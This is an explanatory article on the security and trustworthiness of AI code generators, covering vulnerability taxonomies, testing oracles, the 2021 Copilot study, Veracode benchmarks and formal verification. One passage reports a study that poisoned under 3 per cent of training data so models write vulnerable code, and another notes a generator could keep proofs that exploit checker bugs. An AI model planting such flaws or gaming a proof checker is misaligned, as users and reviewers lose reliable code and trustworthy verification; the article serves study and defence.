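# Security and the Trustworthiness of AI Code Generators

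## What an AI code generator is and how the security of code is judged

An AI code generator is a language model, or a tool built on one, that writes program code from a description in ordinary language. Someone who types "calculate the factorial of a given number in Python" gets back a few lines of Python that do so. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, made the idea familiar to programmers by finishing their lines as they typed. Newer products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex take on whole tasks. Researchers who study the trustworthiness of these tools ask when people are justified in relying on the resulting software. Much of their work concerns security, which means whether an attacker could use the finished program to harm its owner or users.

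### How a generator produces a program

A language model works on tokens, which are short fragments of text. During pre-training, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Program code is text too, so the same procedure works on it. Liguori and Cotroneo's *Trustworthiness for AI Code Generators* describes the usual training data as millions of lines in several programming languages, with some code on its own and some paired with a description in words. The pairs let a model connect a request with a program that fulfils it.

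To write a program, the model treats the request as the beginning of a text. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same request can produce a safe program one time and an unsafe one the next. Public code contains many insecure patterns, and next-token prediction gives common patterns a high probability whether or not they are secure. After pre-training, companies train the model further by rewarding useful answers, often code that passes tests, but this training favours secure code only to the extent that the reward includes security.

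A completion tool suggests a line or a function inside the editor, and the programmer sees each suggestion before accepting it. A coding agent is a code generator that also reads files, runs commands and revises its own work over many steps. Given a bug report, an agent can search the project for the cause, change several files, run the tests, fix what fails and submit the result as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that other people can review before it enters the project. If a person reviews the agent's work, they do so at the end and have far more code to check at once than with a completion tool.

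Agents now account for a large share of new code. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they attributed about 47 per cent of the previous month's work code to agents alone, 38 per cent to their own writing with some AI help and 27 per cent to unaided work. These averages total more than 100 per cent because JetBrains offered answers in broad bands and used the midpoints. Developers may also misjudge their own habits, so the survey can only support an estimate of roughly half for the agents' share. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives a count that does not depend on memory, though it measures the share of pull requests, or proposed code changes, rather than of lines. On GitHub, the largest site for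 hosting code, the share that began as an agent's draft rose from 17 per cent in March 2026 to over 40 per cent in September.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust in an AI code generator is a person's or organisation's willingness to rely on its output, while trustworthiness is whatever about the generator and its output would justify that reliance. Everyday speech doesn't distinguish the two, but either can exist without the other.

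Engineers drew this distinction long before language models wrote code. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) settled much of the vocabulary of dependable computing, which developed around systems whose failure is expensive or deadly. It defines trust as "accepted dependence". System A depends on system B to the extent that B's failures would affect A. A trusts B when A, or someone acting for A, judges that level of dependence acceptable. The judgement may be explicit, even part of a contract, but it may also be unthinking, or unwilling if A has no alternative to B.

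Avižienis and colleagues measure A's trust in B by how far A lacks ways to cope with B's failures. By that measure, a programmer who pastes generated code straight into a product trusts the generator a great deal, regardless of how much trust the programmer reports on a questionnaire.

Trustworthiness, as distinct from security, has been treated as essentially the same idea as dependability. The original definition of dependability is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably ...". A second definition says that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. What is acceptable depends on the use, so a generator that is good enough for a script someone will run once and delete may be nowhere near good enough for a bank's login page. A dependable system doesn't have to be perfect, since no system is ever totally secure.

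Trust is too high when it exceeds what the generator's record warrants. Vulnerable code then reaches users because nobody thought a check was necessary. De Luca (2024), in *Training and Research Activities Report*, gives one reason to expect this, which is that the tools are so easy to use that they attract people without the security skills to notice a flaw. When trust is too low, a team may throw away sound code or spend hours rewriting it, and the replacement may be no safer. Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development*, say the practical aim is to know when to trust a suggestion, so that developers accept good code and reject bad code. When a system relies on another that is not dependable enough, Avižienis and colleagues suggest improving the second system, depending on it less, or adding a way to tolerate its failures.

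### Vulnerabilities and the lists that name them

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. An attack may damage confidentiality (someone reads data they should not), integrity (someone alters data they should not) or availability (people entitled to use the service cannot). In dependable computing, a vulnerability is an internal fault that allows an external fault to cause harm. A fault can remain dormant for years until something activates it.

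In an example from Liguori and Cotroneo, a user requests code that takes a name from a web request and returns it in a response. The generated Python joins the name to the words "Your name is" and sends the result to the visitor's browser. A visitor called Anna sees "Your name is Anna", which is what the user asked for. But if an attacker prepares a link in which the "name" is JavaScript and gets a victim to click on it, the site inserts the script into its page, and the victim's browser runs it as though the site's owner had written it. The script may then be able to read the victim's data on that site or act in the victim's name. Replacing `name` with `escape(name)` fixes this by converting the characters that mark a script into harmless text.

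Security specialists call this cross-site scripting. It is CWE-79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public numbered list of types of flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, created the list in 2006, and it has grown to nearly 1,000 entries. The numbers let researchers compare results, but the categories overlap. Liguori and Cotroneo, for example, attach three CWE labels to the one missing call: CWE-79, CWE-80 (a narrower form of the same flaw) and CWE-116 (improper encoding or escaping of output). A study that counts labels will therefore get a different total from one that counts faulty programs.

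A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry is a public, numbered record of one specific vulnerability in one specific product. MITRE launched the CVE list in 1999. According to MITRE's *History* of the project, CWE, which classifies types of weakness, grew out of rough categories that the CVE team had drawn up for its own use. Newly generated code can contain a CWE-79 flaw, but the flaw will ordinarily have no CVE unless the code ends up in a released product and somebody reports it.

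The OWASP Top 10 is a coarser list than CWE. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation, publishes it every few years to rank the most serious kinds of risk in web applications. Each of its ten categories groups many CWE entries. For example, category A01 in the 2025 edition is Broken Access Control, which covers failures to stop people from doing things they don't have permission to do. Researchers often use the Top 10 to decide which flaws to look for. This is sensible for websites, but it misses many flaws in other software, such as memory errors in C programs.

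### Deciding whether a program is secure

Every measurement in this field needs an oracle, a procedure that decides whether a program is correct or secure. Three kinds are common, and the page that greets Anna shows how they differ.

A functional test checks whether a program does what the user asked on expected inputs. Here it would send the name "Anna" and check that the reply is "Your name is Anna". Both the vulnerable and the repaired versions pass, because an ordinary name doesn't trigger the fault. Most generators are nonetheless evaluated with functional tests. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, note that standard benchmarks often measure whether code works but not whether it is secure.

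Static analyzers, including the widely used CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit, look for patterns of vulnerable code without running the program. A rule for cross-site scripting, for example, might flag any path by which data from a web request reaches the page without being escaped. Static analysis takes little compute, so it can be applied to thousands of programs, and it can examine branches that no test reaches. However, an analyzer may wrongly flag code that cleans the data by a method its rules do not cover, and it will miss a flaw for which nobody has written a rule. De Luca explains that generated code is also harder to analyze because it is often a fragment, perhaps without the import lines at the top of a Python file, and many analyzers need a complete program before they can model it.

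An exploit test runs an actual attack and records whether it succeeds. For example, the tester might enter a script where the program expects a name and check whether the program returns it unchanged. A successful attack leaves little doubt that the code is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only that this attack did not work, and a cleverer one might. Exploit tests also need a program that runs, and someone has to devise a suitable attack for each task, so studies that use them tend to cover fewer kinds of program.

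Researchers describe an oracle's mistakes with four terms. A false positive is an alarm over safe code, and a false negative is a flaw that the oracle misses. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. Recall is the share of real flaws that the oracle finds. Take an invented case in which 100 programs include 20 vulnerable ones, and an analyzer flags 25 programs, 15 of them correctly:

| | Analyzer flags it | Analyzer passes it | Total |
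|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 15 | 5 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Safe | 10 (false positives) | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent, and recall is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Many papers combine the two in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 67 per cent here. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is higher, at 85 per cent. It is a poor guide when flaws are rare, because an analyzer that never raised an alarm would miss every flaw in these programs and still score 80 per cent.

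The same table shows how an oracle's errors can distort a study's headline figure. A study that relied on this analyzer would report that 25 per cent of the programs were vulnerable, when the true figure is 20. An analyzer with different errors could just as easily lead it to report too few. To find out which has happened, researchers have to check the programs by other means, usually by having experts read the code, and experts also make mistakes and disagree.

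### Where the research area came from

Researchers were testing the security of generated code within months of Copilot's first release. In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot programming tasks in which a security mistake was easy to make, and found that about 40 per cent of the resulting programs were vulnerable.

Liguori and Cotroneo, of the University of Naples Federico II, then took the question to dependability engineers in a talk at IFIP Working Group 10.4's *85th Meeting* (2024), held that February on Saint Simon's Island, Georgia. In 1980, the same working group helped set up the committee whose long work on terminology led to the definitions of trust and dependability above.

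In the talk, the speakers asked how to test whether code generators are "robust and secure". By robustness they meant that two descriptions with the same meaning should yield the same code. One programmer might write "move ESI into EAX register" and another "contents of ESI in EAX" (both are storage slots inside a processor), and each should get the same instruction. To test this at scale, the Naples researchers altered descriptions by swapping or dropping words. Checking by hand whether each kept its meaning would have taken too long, so they used a separate model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and kept an altered description only if its similarity to the original was above 0.80, where 1 is the maximum. The generators performed best on reworded requests when the researchers had also reworded half or all of the training descriptions.

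That threshold is itself a debatable oracle. Two sentences can be very similar even if one of them omits a variable's name, and it is then unclear whether the same code is still the right answer. Sensitivity to wording is still a concern for security. If rewording a task can change the code, a test that uses one wording per task covers only a small part of how people will use the tool.

Roberta De Luca's doctoral project on security began at Naples in November 2023 under Cotroneo's supervision. De Luca's *Towards Safer AI Code Generators* describes three lines of work: detection (finding vulnerabilities in existing code), patching (removing a vulnerability while keeping the program working), and controlled vulnerability injection (deliberately planting known flaws). The work on detection and patching has produced two tools, DeVAIC and PatchitPy. The argument for injection is that finding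 and fixing flaws does not show how easily someone can induce a model to write them.

In a second Naples thesis, *Assessing and enhancing code quality in the era of AI-developed software*, Improta (2025) argues that researchers have treated insecure output as separate symptoms when a root cause lies in the training data, which may be accidentally poor or deliberately corrupted. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked work on secure code generation fifth in importance across AI security.

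## Why security is held to be central to trust in generated code

Generated code can give wrong answers, run slowly or be hard to change. Among qualities other than correctness, researchers study security most. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) classifies 109 papers on such qualities and finds that about a third deal with security. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 149 papers, calls security "the central obstacle for deployment".

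The case for giving security this place has five steps:

1. A secure program and a vulnerable one can behave identically on ordinary inputs, so functional tests cannot tell them apart.
2. An attacker chooses the input, so a low average failure rate does not limit the harm.
3. Many users cannot judge the code themselves.
4. One generator serves many projects, so its errors repeat across them.
5. Someone can corrupt the generator itself.

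### Two pages that look the same

CodeQL's *Reflected server-side cross-site scripting*, a page of documentation for the analyzer, sets a vulnerable and a safe version of the Naples group's greeting page side by side. In outline they are:

```python
def greet_unsafe():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    return make_response("Your name is " + name)

def greet_safe():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
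    return make_response("Your name is " + escape(name))
```

Here is what each sends to the browser for three different names:

| Name entered | Unsafe page sends | Safe page sends |
|---|---|---|
| `Anna` | `Your name is Anna` | `Your name is Anna` |
| `O'Brien` | `Your name is O'Brien` | `Your name is O&#39;Brien` |
| `<script>alert(1)</script>` | `Your name is <script>alert(1)</script>` | `Your name is &lt;script&gt;alert(1)&lt;/script&gt;` |

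The script in the last row only opens a small box showing the number 1. Testers like it because the box proves that the browser ran code supplied by a visitor. On the safe page, the browser displays the tag as text and runs nothing.

Both pages pass a functional test that uses the name Anna, as before, but the name O'Brien can give a different result. The safe page sends a code for the apostrophe, which the browser displays as an apostrophe, so the visitor sees no difference. But a crude test that looked for the exact characters "O'Brien" in the response would pass the vulnerable page and fail the safe one.

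A tester could add the script tag to the tests, which would immediately show the difference between the two pages. Functional tests usually omit it because testers derive them from the request, which was for a greeting. Sometimes even the right input doesn't produce a visible difference. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark that runs functional and security tests on the same program, describes two programs that receive an unsafe file path. Both return nothing and exit normally, but the secure one rejects the path, while the vulnerable one tries to open the file and fails. The researchers had to record what each program did as it ran to tell them apart.

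A program can also be secure but fail to do what was asked. In an example from *DeepGuard* (2026), a model escaped the visitor's name but left out the paragraph tags the task required, so its page failed the functional test.

Models still make the original mistake. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) shows a greeting page written by OpenAI's o4-mini that inserts the name without escaping it. *SecPI* (2026) sets the same task in C, as a function that builds a welcome message for a web page, and the untuned model's reasoning never mentioned escaping. The problem extends beyond toy pages. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects. CSET warns that benchmarks that test only whether code works may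 encourage companies to put security second when they train models.

### The attacker's choice of input

Engineers often describe reliability with an average. Suppose that one in every million visitors to the unsafe page types something containing a tag, and that the page works for everybody else. That failure rate would be excellent if failures came only by chance, but an attacker can send a tag every time and make the page fail every time. The average depends on how often ordinary people happen to enter a bad input, so it doesn't measure the risk of attack, which depends on whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find and use.

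The effort needed to find a bug gives some protection. A bug triggered by one input in a trillion is usually harder to find than a bug triggered by one in ten, and attackers can't reach some bugs at all. Attackers don't have to search for the bug in the greeting page, since they all know about script tags.

Subtler flaws are getting easier to find. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes using an AI model to fuzz zlib, a widely used compression library. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones break it. Others had already fuzzed zlib, but the model wrote new fuzzing programs, and the best of them found bugs in states that arise only when the operating system holds up the flow of data. Trail of Bits adds that weaker models tend to report crashes that nobody could trigger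 under real-world conditions, so a count of crashes overstates the danger.

The share of a generator's programs that are vulnerable is an average over programs rather than over inputs. It matters because an attacker picks the input but normally has no say in which program the generator wrote. The owner of a single site is better off with a generator that omits escaping in one program out of a hundred than with one that omits it in half. The lower rate gives less protection across thousands of sites, because an attacker can try the same malicious tag on all of them and concentrate on those where it works.

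### Users, repetition and corruption

Both of those steps hold for code that people write, too. The other three have more to do with generators.

An ordinary visitor to a website would notice a slow page but not a missing call to `escape`. De Luca worries about people who lack security skills, and they are unlikely to notice it either. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it secure. In "vibe coding", people describe what they want in words and never deal with the code. GitHub nonetheless makes Copilot's users "responsible for ensuring the security and quality of their code", as Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori note in *DeVAIC* (2024). Expertise is only a partial remedy, since the tools can produce code faster than specialists can read it.

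People who cannot judge generated code themselves have reason to distrust it when nobody competent checks it before it runs. Few airline passengers could inspect an aircraft, but they fly because someone competent has. CSET expects large, well-funded organisations to cope better than those short of money or staff.

Some evidence suggests that code generators repeat the same errors. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found 82 cases of passwords, keys or other credentials in plain text in generated snippets. Many of the snippets for Flask, a Python toolkit for websites, had the site's secret key written into the code. Flask uses that key to sign the cookies that identify a visitor, so anyone who learns it may be able to forge a cookie and pose as another user. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared code by people and by several models in Python, Java and C. The models'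 functions were about half as long as human ones and more templated, and their styles were more like one another than like human code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), from the Naples group, also found that generated code was more repetitive and had more high-severity vulnerabilities.

Similar style does not prove that two programs share a flaw, and people also repeat one another's mistakes when they copy the same forum answer or use the same library. But a flaw found in a library can get a single CVE entry, and the library's maintainers can issue a single update. If a generator has written the same flaw into a thousand separate projects, no common record connects them, and each owner has to find and fix it alone. A better version of the generator would help future projects but would not fix existing code.

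In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) got models to write vulnerable code by poisoning less than 3 per cent of their training data, without making the pre-trained models' code measurably less correct. An attacker who does this can influence the program as well as its input. The measured share of vulnerable programs is then less reassuring, because the attacker can target requests that the measurement did not include.

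### Security as part of correctness

One objection is that security is part of correctness. The user wanted a page that shows a visitor's name, and a page that runs the name as a program does not do that. The vulnerable page is therefore incorrect, and there were too few tests to reveal it. If the specification had read "display the name as text, whatever characters it contains", nobody would need the word "security" to describe the flaw. The same applies to any other vulnerability, since a flaw counts as one only because it departs from what the owner intended.

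This is right conceptually, but in practice hardly anyone writes the full specification. The request for the greeting page in Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori's *Secure Code Generation*, for example, doesn't mention dangerous characters. The missing requirements are also hard to test. A functional requirement usually specifies the right result for a given input, and a few examples give reasonable evidence that a program meets it. A security requirement typically rules out some outcome for every input, so a program can pass any number of examples and still violate it. The requirement may also concern something the program does while running, such as opening a file, that doesn't appear in the output.

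Patir and colleagues supply the missing specification one piece at a time. Each of their security tests specifies an attack and an outcome that the attack must not achieve. The program may reject the input, clean it or pass it to a safer function, as long as the attack fails. Someone still has to think of the attack. Calling security a part of correctness doesn't reduce that work, and makes it easier to forget that writing the usual correctness tests doesn't involve it.

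### Maintainability, readability and the ISO standard

ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for describing software quality, lists security as one of several characteristics and does not rank it above the others. *Automatic Programming* (2024) lists the eight characteristics in the earlier edition: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, usability, reliability, security, maintainability and portability. The 2023 edition adds safety as a ninth and renames usability "interaction capability" and portability "flexibility".

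Software practitioners may not put security first either. Sun and colleagues report that practitioners in their two online workshops prioritized maintainability, meaning how easily developers can understand and change code, and readability, which the standard does not list as a characteristic. Kadam repeats the finding in a review of 628 studies. Sun and colleagues also suspect that researchers favour security partly because existing analyzers make it easy to measure. Maintainability arguably comes before security, because developers cannot safely repair a program they do not understand.

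The workshops are weak evidence for ranking these concerns. They had 15 participants from seven organisations, and three of the 15 had co-written the paper. Each session began with a presentation of the paper's own literature review and continued as an open discussion, with no predetermined questions. Maintainability was the dominant concern, especially for large systems with components 10 to 15 years old, but security risks also came up repeatedly in the first workshop, particularly for C and C++.

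A better reply is that owners of hard-to-read code can see how much time it takes up and decide when to fix it, whereas a vulnerability may do no harm for years and then a great deal when an attacker chooses to exploit it. Some of the victims will be visitors who didn't choose the generator. Security is therefore a condition of relying on any program that strangers can reach. For a script that one analyst runs on trusted data, readability may well matter more.

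The objection is still useful to security researchers, because only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality besides the one they set out to improve. Most studies would therefore not show whether a technique that made code safer also made it harder to maintain.

### Checking or proving the code instead

Another answer, from engineers, is to check the generated code instead of trusting the generator. This would address several of the steps at once, because users would not need to judge the code, repeated errors would fail the check each time, and even a corrupted generator could do little harm.

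Trust in generated code then depends on how well the code is checked. *SWE-Proof* (2026) added formal specifications to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects, and used them to check patches written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed.

A machine-checked proof is a much stronger check. It starts from a formal specification, which states in mathematical language what a program must do. The specification usually consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the results. The proof proceeds in logical steps from the precondition to the postcondition, and a program called a proof checker inspects every step. If the check succeeds, the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition, including inputs that no tester or attacker has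 thought of. A sound checker rejects any wrong step, regardless of who wrote the proof.

Several languages support this way of working. In Dafny, programmers write the conditions beside the code, and an automated solver looks for the proof. Verus does much the same for programs in Rust. In Lean, programmers generally write more of the proof themselves, and a small core program called the kernel checks it.

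*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write code from 12,504 formal specifications and prove that the code met them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. On the narrower task of verification in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. Models have since become much more capable in Lean, and in 2026 Anthropic announced a complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines.

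Writing the specification is now the harder part, and *SWE-Proof* names it as the key unmet challenge. For the greeting page, a specification might require that the text after "Your name is" never contain the character `<`. The safe page meets this requirement, but so does a page that never prints the name. Requiring that visitors see exactly the name they typed would rule out the second page, but stating that requirement formally involves describing how browsers read HTML.

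Models that write their own specifications may choose ones that are too weak. *TrustedCode* (2026), which used the verification tool Why3, found that its model could not handle highly complex postconditions and fell back on the simplest specification available. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested models on 303 C functions and reports only modest success, which improved when people supplied a stronger starting specification. A failure can also be hard to interpret because, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out, the specification may be wrong or the model may just be poor at proofs. A user who cannot read Python is unlikely to understand a formal specification either, so if the generator writes both, the user still has to trust the generator.

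*AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* reports that an AI agent translated the zlib library from C into Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for anything under a gigabyte. This is a strong guarantee for honest users, but it covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, and an attacker can build a file by hand.

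kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what fuzzing a verified zlib turned up. Over 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors at all, which is impressive for this sort of software. The fuzzing did find two bugs outside the proofs. One let an attacker put the program out of action, and nobody had written a specification that ruled it out. The other was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. It lay in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code on which the compiled program depends and which the proofs assume to be correct.

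The trusted computing base is the set of components that a proof takes for granted. It includes the proof checker, which can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which AI had helped to produce and Lean had accepted. It exploited a fault in Lean's kernel, according to the Lean developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers issued a fix within an hour of the formal report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 accepted. Such bugs are a small risk when the author is honest, but they matter more if a generator tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts, because that process can find a bug in the checker as readily as a real proof.

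Companies already use verified code where the specification is well understood. Slides from the developers of Lean (2026) describe an Amazon service that adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. More than 12,000 lines of Lean proof show that the noise has the right mathematical distribution. Engineers still have to trust the custom tool that turns the verified Lean into the code that runs. Most web applications have no comparable specification, and their owners have to rely on tests, analyzers and reviewers.

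## The Copilot experiment and the comparison with human programmers

The more often a code generator makes security mistakes, the more tests, analyzers and reviewers have to catch. GitHub released Copilot as a technical preview in June 2021 and acknowledged that it had learned from public code containing insecure patterns. OpenAI had checked the output of Codex, the family of models behind Copilot, for only one kind of security weakness, poorly chosen encryption settings. That August, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reported the first systematic measurement of how often a generator produces insecure code.

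### The 89 scenarios

The researchers wrote 89 scenarios for three experiments. For the largest, they started with MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous CWE types, set aside seven that their method could not examine, and wrote three scenarios in Python or C for each of the other 18. In the second, they gave Copilot slightly different versions of a single database task to see how the wording and the surrounding code affected the result. In the third, they asked for circuit designs in Verilog, a hardware language that appeared less often in Copilot's training data.

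Each scenario was an unfinished program that did not yet contain the flaw, but a simple, working completion could introduce it. The researchers preferred examples from CodeQL's documentation, then from MITRE's CWE entries, and invented the rest. One scenario, a small Flask site with a comment asking for a function that says hello to the user, closely resembles the greeting page. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion passed the name to a page template, which may or may not escape it. The third put the name into the reply without escaping it, and the fourth escaped it first with `escape`.

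For each scenario, the researchers asked Copilot for 25 suggestions. They discarded duplicates and anything that would not compile after trivial repairs, such as adding a missing bracket. CodeQL then checked each program for the one flaw the scenario was about, and where it could not, the researchers read the code themselves. They counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely was, so they treated the template suggestion as safe, along with a suggestion that assembled a dangerous database query but ended before sending it.

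### What Copilot wrote

The overall figure of about 40 per cent covers 1,689 usable programs from all three experiments. In the main experiment, 477 of 1,084 programs (44 per cent) were vulnerable, so the rate in the other two together must have been about a third. C programs were vulnerable more often (50 per cent) than Python programs (38 per cent). Copilot's top-ranked suggestion, which the editor offers by default, was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 main scenarios.

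The share of vulnerable programs varied widely by type of flaw. In the cross-site scripting scenarios, only 12 of 63 programs were vulnerable, compared with 55 of 66 in the command injection scenarios, where an attacker can slip extra instructions into a command that the program passes to the operating system. Copilot did worst in the scenarios where a C program must check that a request for memory succeeded before using the memory, with 58 of 66 programs vulnerable.

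Two scenarios came close to a controlled test of how much the surrounding code matters. Both asked for a function to check whether a website visitor was a moderator. In one version, 11 of 22 programs had credentials written into the code. In the other, the existing code followed good practice by loading the database password from outside the program, and only 1 of 22 programs had the flaw. Pearce and colleagues suggest that good practice tends to appear beside good practice in the training data, so a model given careful code will continue it with careful code. If so, the same tool will give worse suggestions in a project with careless code than in one with careful code.

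### What the 40 per cent means

The researchers chose every scenario because a well-known mistake was easy to make there, so the 40 per cent figure is an estimate of how often Copilot made the mistake when it had the chance. The figure is often read as the share of Copilot's code that was vulnerable, but most everyday programming offers no such chance. Calculating a rate for ordinary work would also require knowing how often the chance arises, which the experiment did not measure.

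Even for the narrower question, the number could be off in either direction. It may be too low because CodeQL looked for only one flaw per scenario, and many programs had others. A badly written login function might expose the database and also store passwords insecurely. The number may also be too high, because nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

In one of the published examples, the scenario creates three random numbers with C's `rand()` function, and Copilot's top suggestion writes each of them as text into a 32-character space. A number of that type can take up to 47 characters, so the researchers counted the program as one that may write past the end of that space. On the Linux system they used, however, `rand()` never returns more than about 2.1 billion, which takes 17 characters with its decimal places, so the text always fits. Writing the text without checking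 its length is still a bad habit, since a later change to the program could introduce larger numbers, but an attacker could not exploit it in this program.

The researchers did not check whether the programs worked as intended. If Copilot was supposed to write code to delete a database record but wrote code that safely updated it instead, they counted the program as secure.

Examining code that developers have kept avoids relying on hand-picked tasks. In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected Copilot snippets from GitHub projects and checked them for every CWE type they could. According to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review of such research, 24.5 per cent of the JavaScript snippets had security issues. This is well below Pearce's 40 per cent, even though Fu and colleagues looked for more kinds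 of flaw. The lower rate is consistent with everyday tasks carrying less risk than Pearce's.

Copilot also improved. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated the Python part of the 2021 experiment with newer versions of the tool, and the share of vulnerable suggestions fell from about 37 to about 27 per cent. Pearce and colleagues had published their scenarios, so they could have been in the newer model's training data. Some of the gain may therefore not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

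### Veracode's tests of newer models

Veracode, a company that sells code-security products, has run a similar test on new models since 2025. According to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do but doesn't mention security. Each function can be completed securely or insecurely. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. Veracode's own static analyzer then checks the code for the flaw.

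The flaw types include cross-site scripting, weak cryptography, SQL injection and log injection. SQL injection lets an attacker run commands on a site's database by typing them into a form. In log injection, the attacker's text ends up in the program's log, where a well-placed line break can make it look like a genuine entry.

The average pass rate was about 55 per cent in 2025 and 56 per cent in summer 2026, while nearly all the code was free of syntax errors. Veracode tested 11 new models for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 68 per cent, and six of the others scored between 50 and 53. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, scored 56 per cent, against 51 for the rest, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026). Models built specially for coding did no better than general ones.

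On 29 October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began. The average had risen to 62 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73 per cent. The company compared this with a "previous high of 68%", but a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. The best score had therefore risen by one percentage point, less than the 1.25 points that a single task is worth on the 80-task test.

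The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, went through the arithmetic and found that the 18 models' scores do average 62 per cent, but that the results by type of flaw do not. Veracode's earlier figures have the same problem:

| Percentage of programs that pass | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
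| Weak cryptography | 86 | 87 | 87.4 |
| SQL injection | 82 | 83 | 83.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Log injection | 13 | 12 | 12.6 |
| Average of these four | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| Average that Veracode reports | 55 | 56 | 62 |

Each type of flaw has 20 tasks, so the last two rows should agree, but one shows an improvement of six points between July and October and the other about one. Veracode has not explained the difference. It may have calculated the results by flaw over a larger group that includes older models, which would hide recent progress. The October test also covered 18 models, compared with 11 in July, so even the six-point rise does not necessarily mean that any particular model improved.

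Veracode explains the wide gap between the flaws by saying that a model can avoid SQL injection by recognising a familiar local pattern, but to avoid cross-site scripting or log injection it must follow a visitor's text through several functions to where it ends up. That sounds plausible, but Copilot's results in 2021 were the reverse, as it avoided cross-site scripting in 81 per cent of programs and SQL injection in only 42 per cent.

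Both the models and the tasks have changed since then. Two of Pearce's three cross-site scripting scenarios made a remedy readily available, and in one of them the program already defined an escape function. A short function also shows little about where its input came from, and an analyzer that assumes the input is unsafe will flag code that would be safe in a program that had cleaned the text earlier. Veracode's 15 per cent pass rate for cross-site scripting may therefore reflect its 20 tasks and its analyzer as much as the models.

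Java had the lowest pass rate of the four languages, at 29 per cent in spring and 31 per cent in October. Veracode hypothesizes that models have learned from a great deal of Java code that predates modern safeguards.

Veracode has a commercial interest in these results. Vonk points out that the October update concludes that a mid-priced model combined with Veracode's scanner is safer than a top model without one. The test also uses that scanner to judge the code, so any false alarm makes the models look worse and the product more necessary. Independent researchers would need the 80 tasks and the generated code to find out how many alarms are false, which matters because static analyzers and real attacks often identify different programs as vulnerable. The series is most useful for comparing models that Veracode tested at the same time, because an analyzer's errors are likely to affect them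 in similar ways.

### Whether people do better

Neither Pearce and colleagues nor Veracode gave their tasks to human programmers, so it is unclear whether a failure rate of 40 per cent is alarming or encouraging. Competent people might fail 5 per cent of the time on the same tasks, or 60 per cent.

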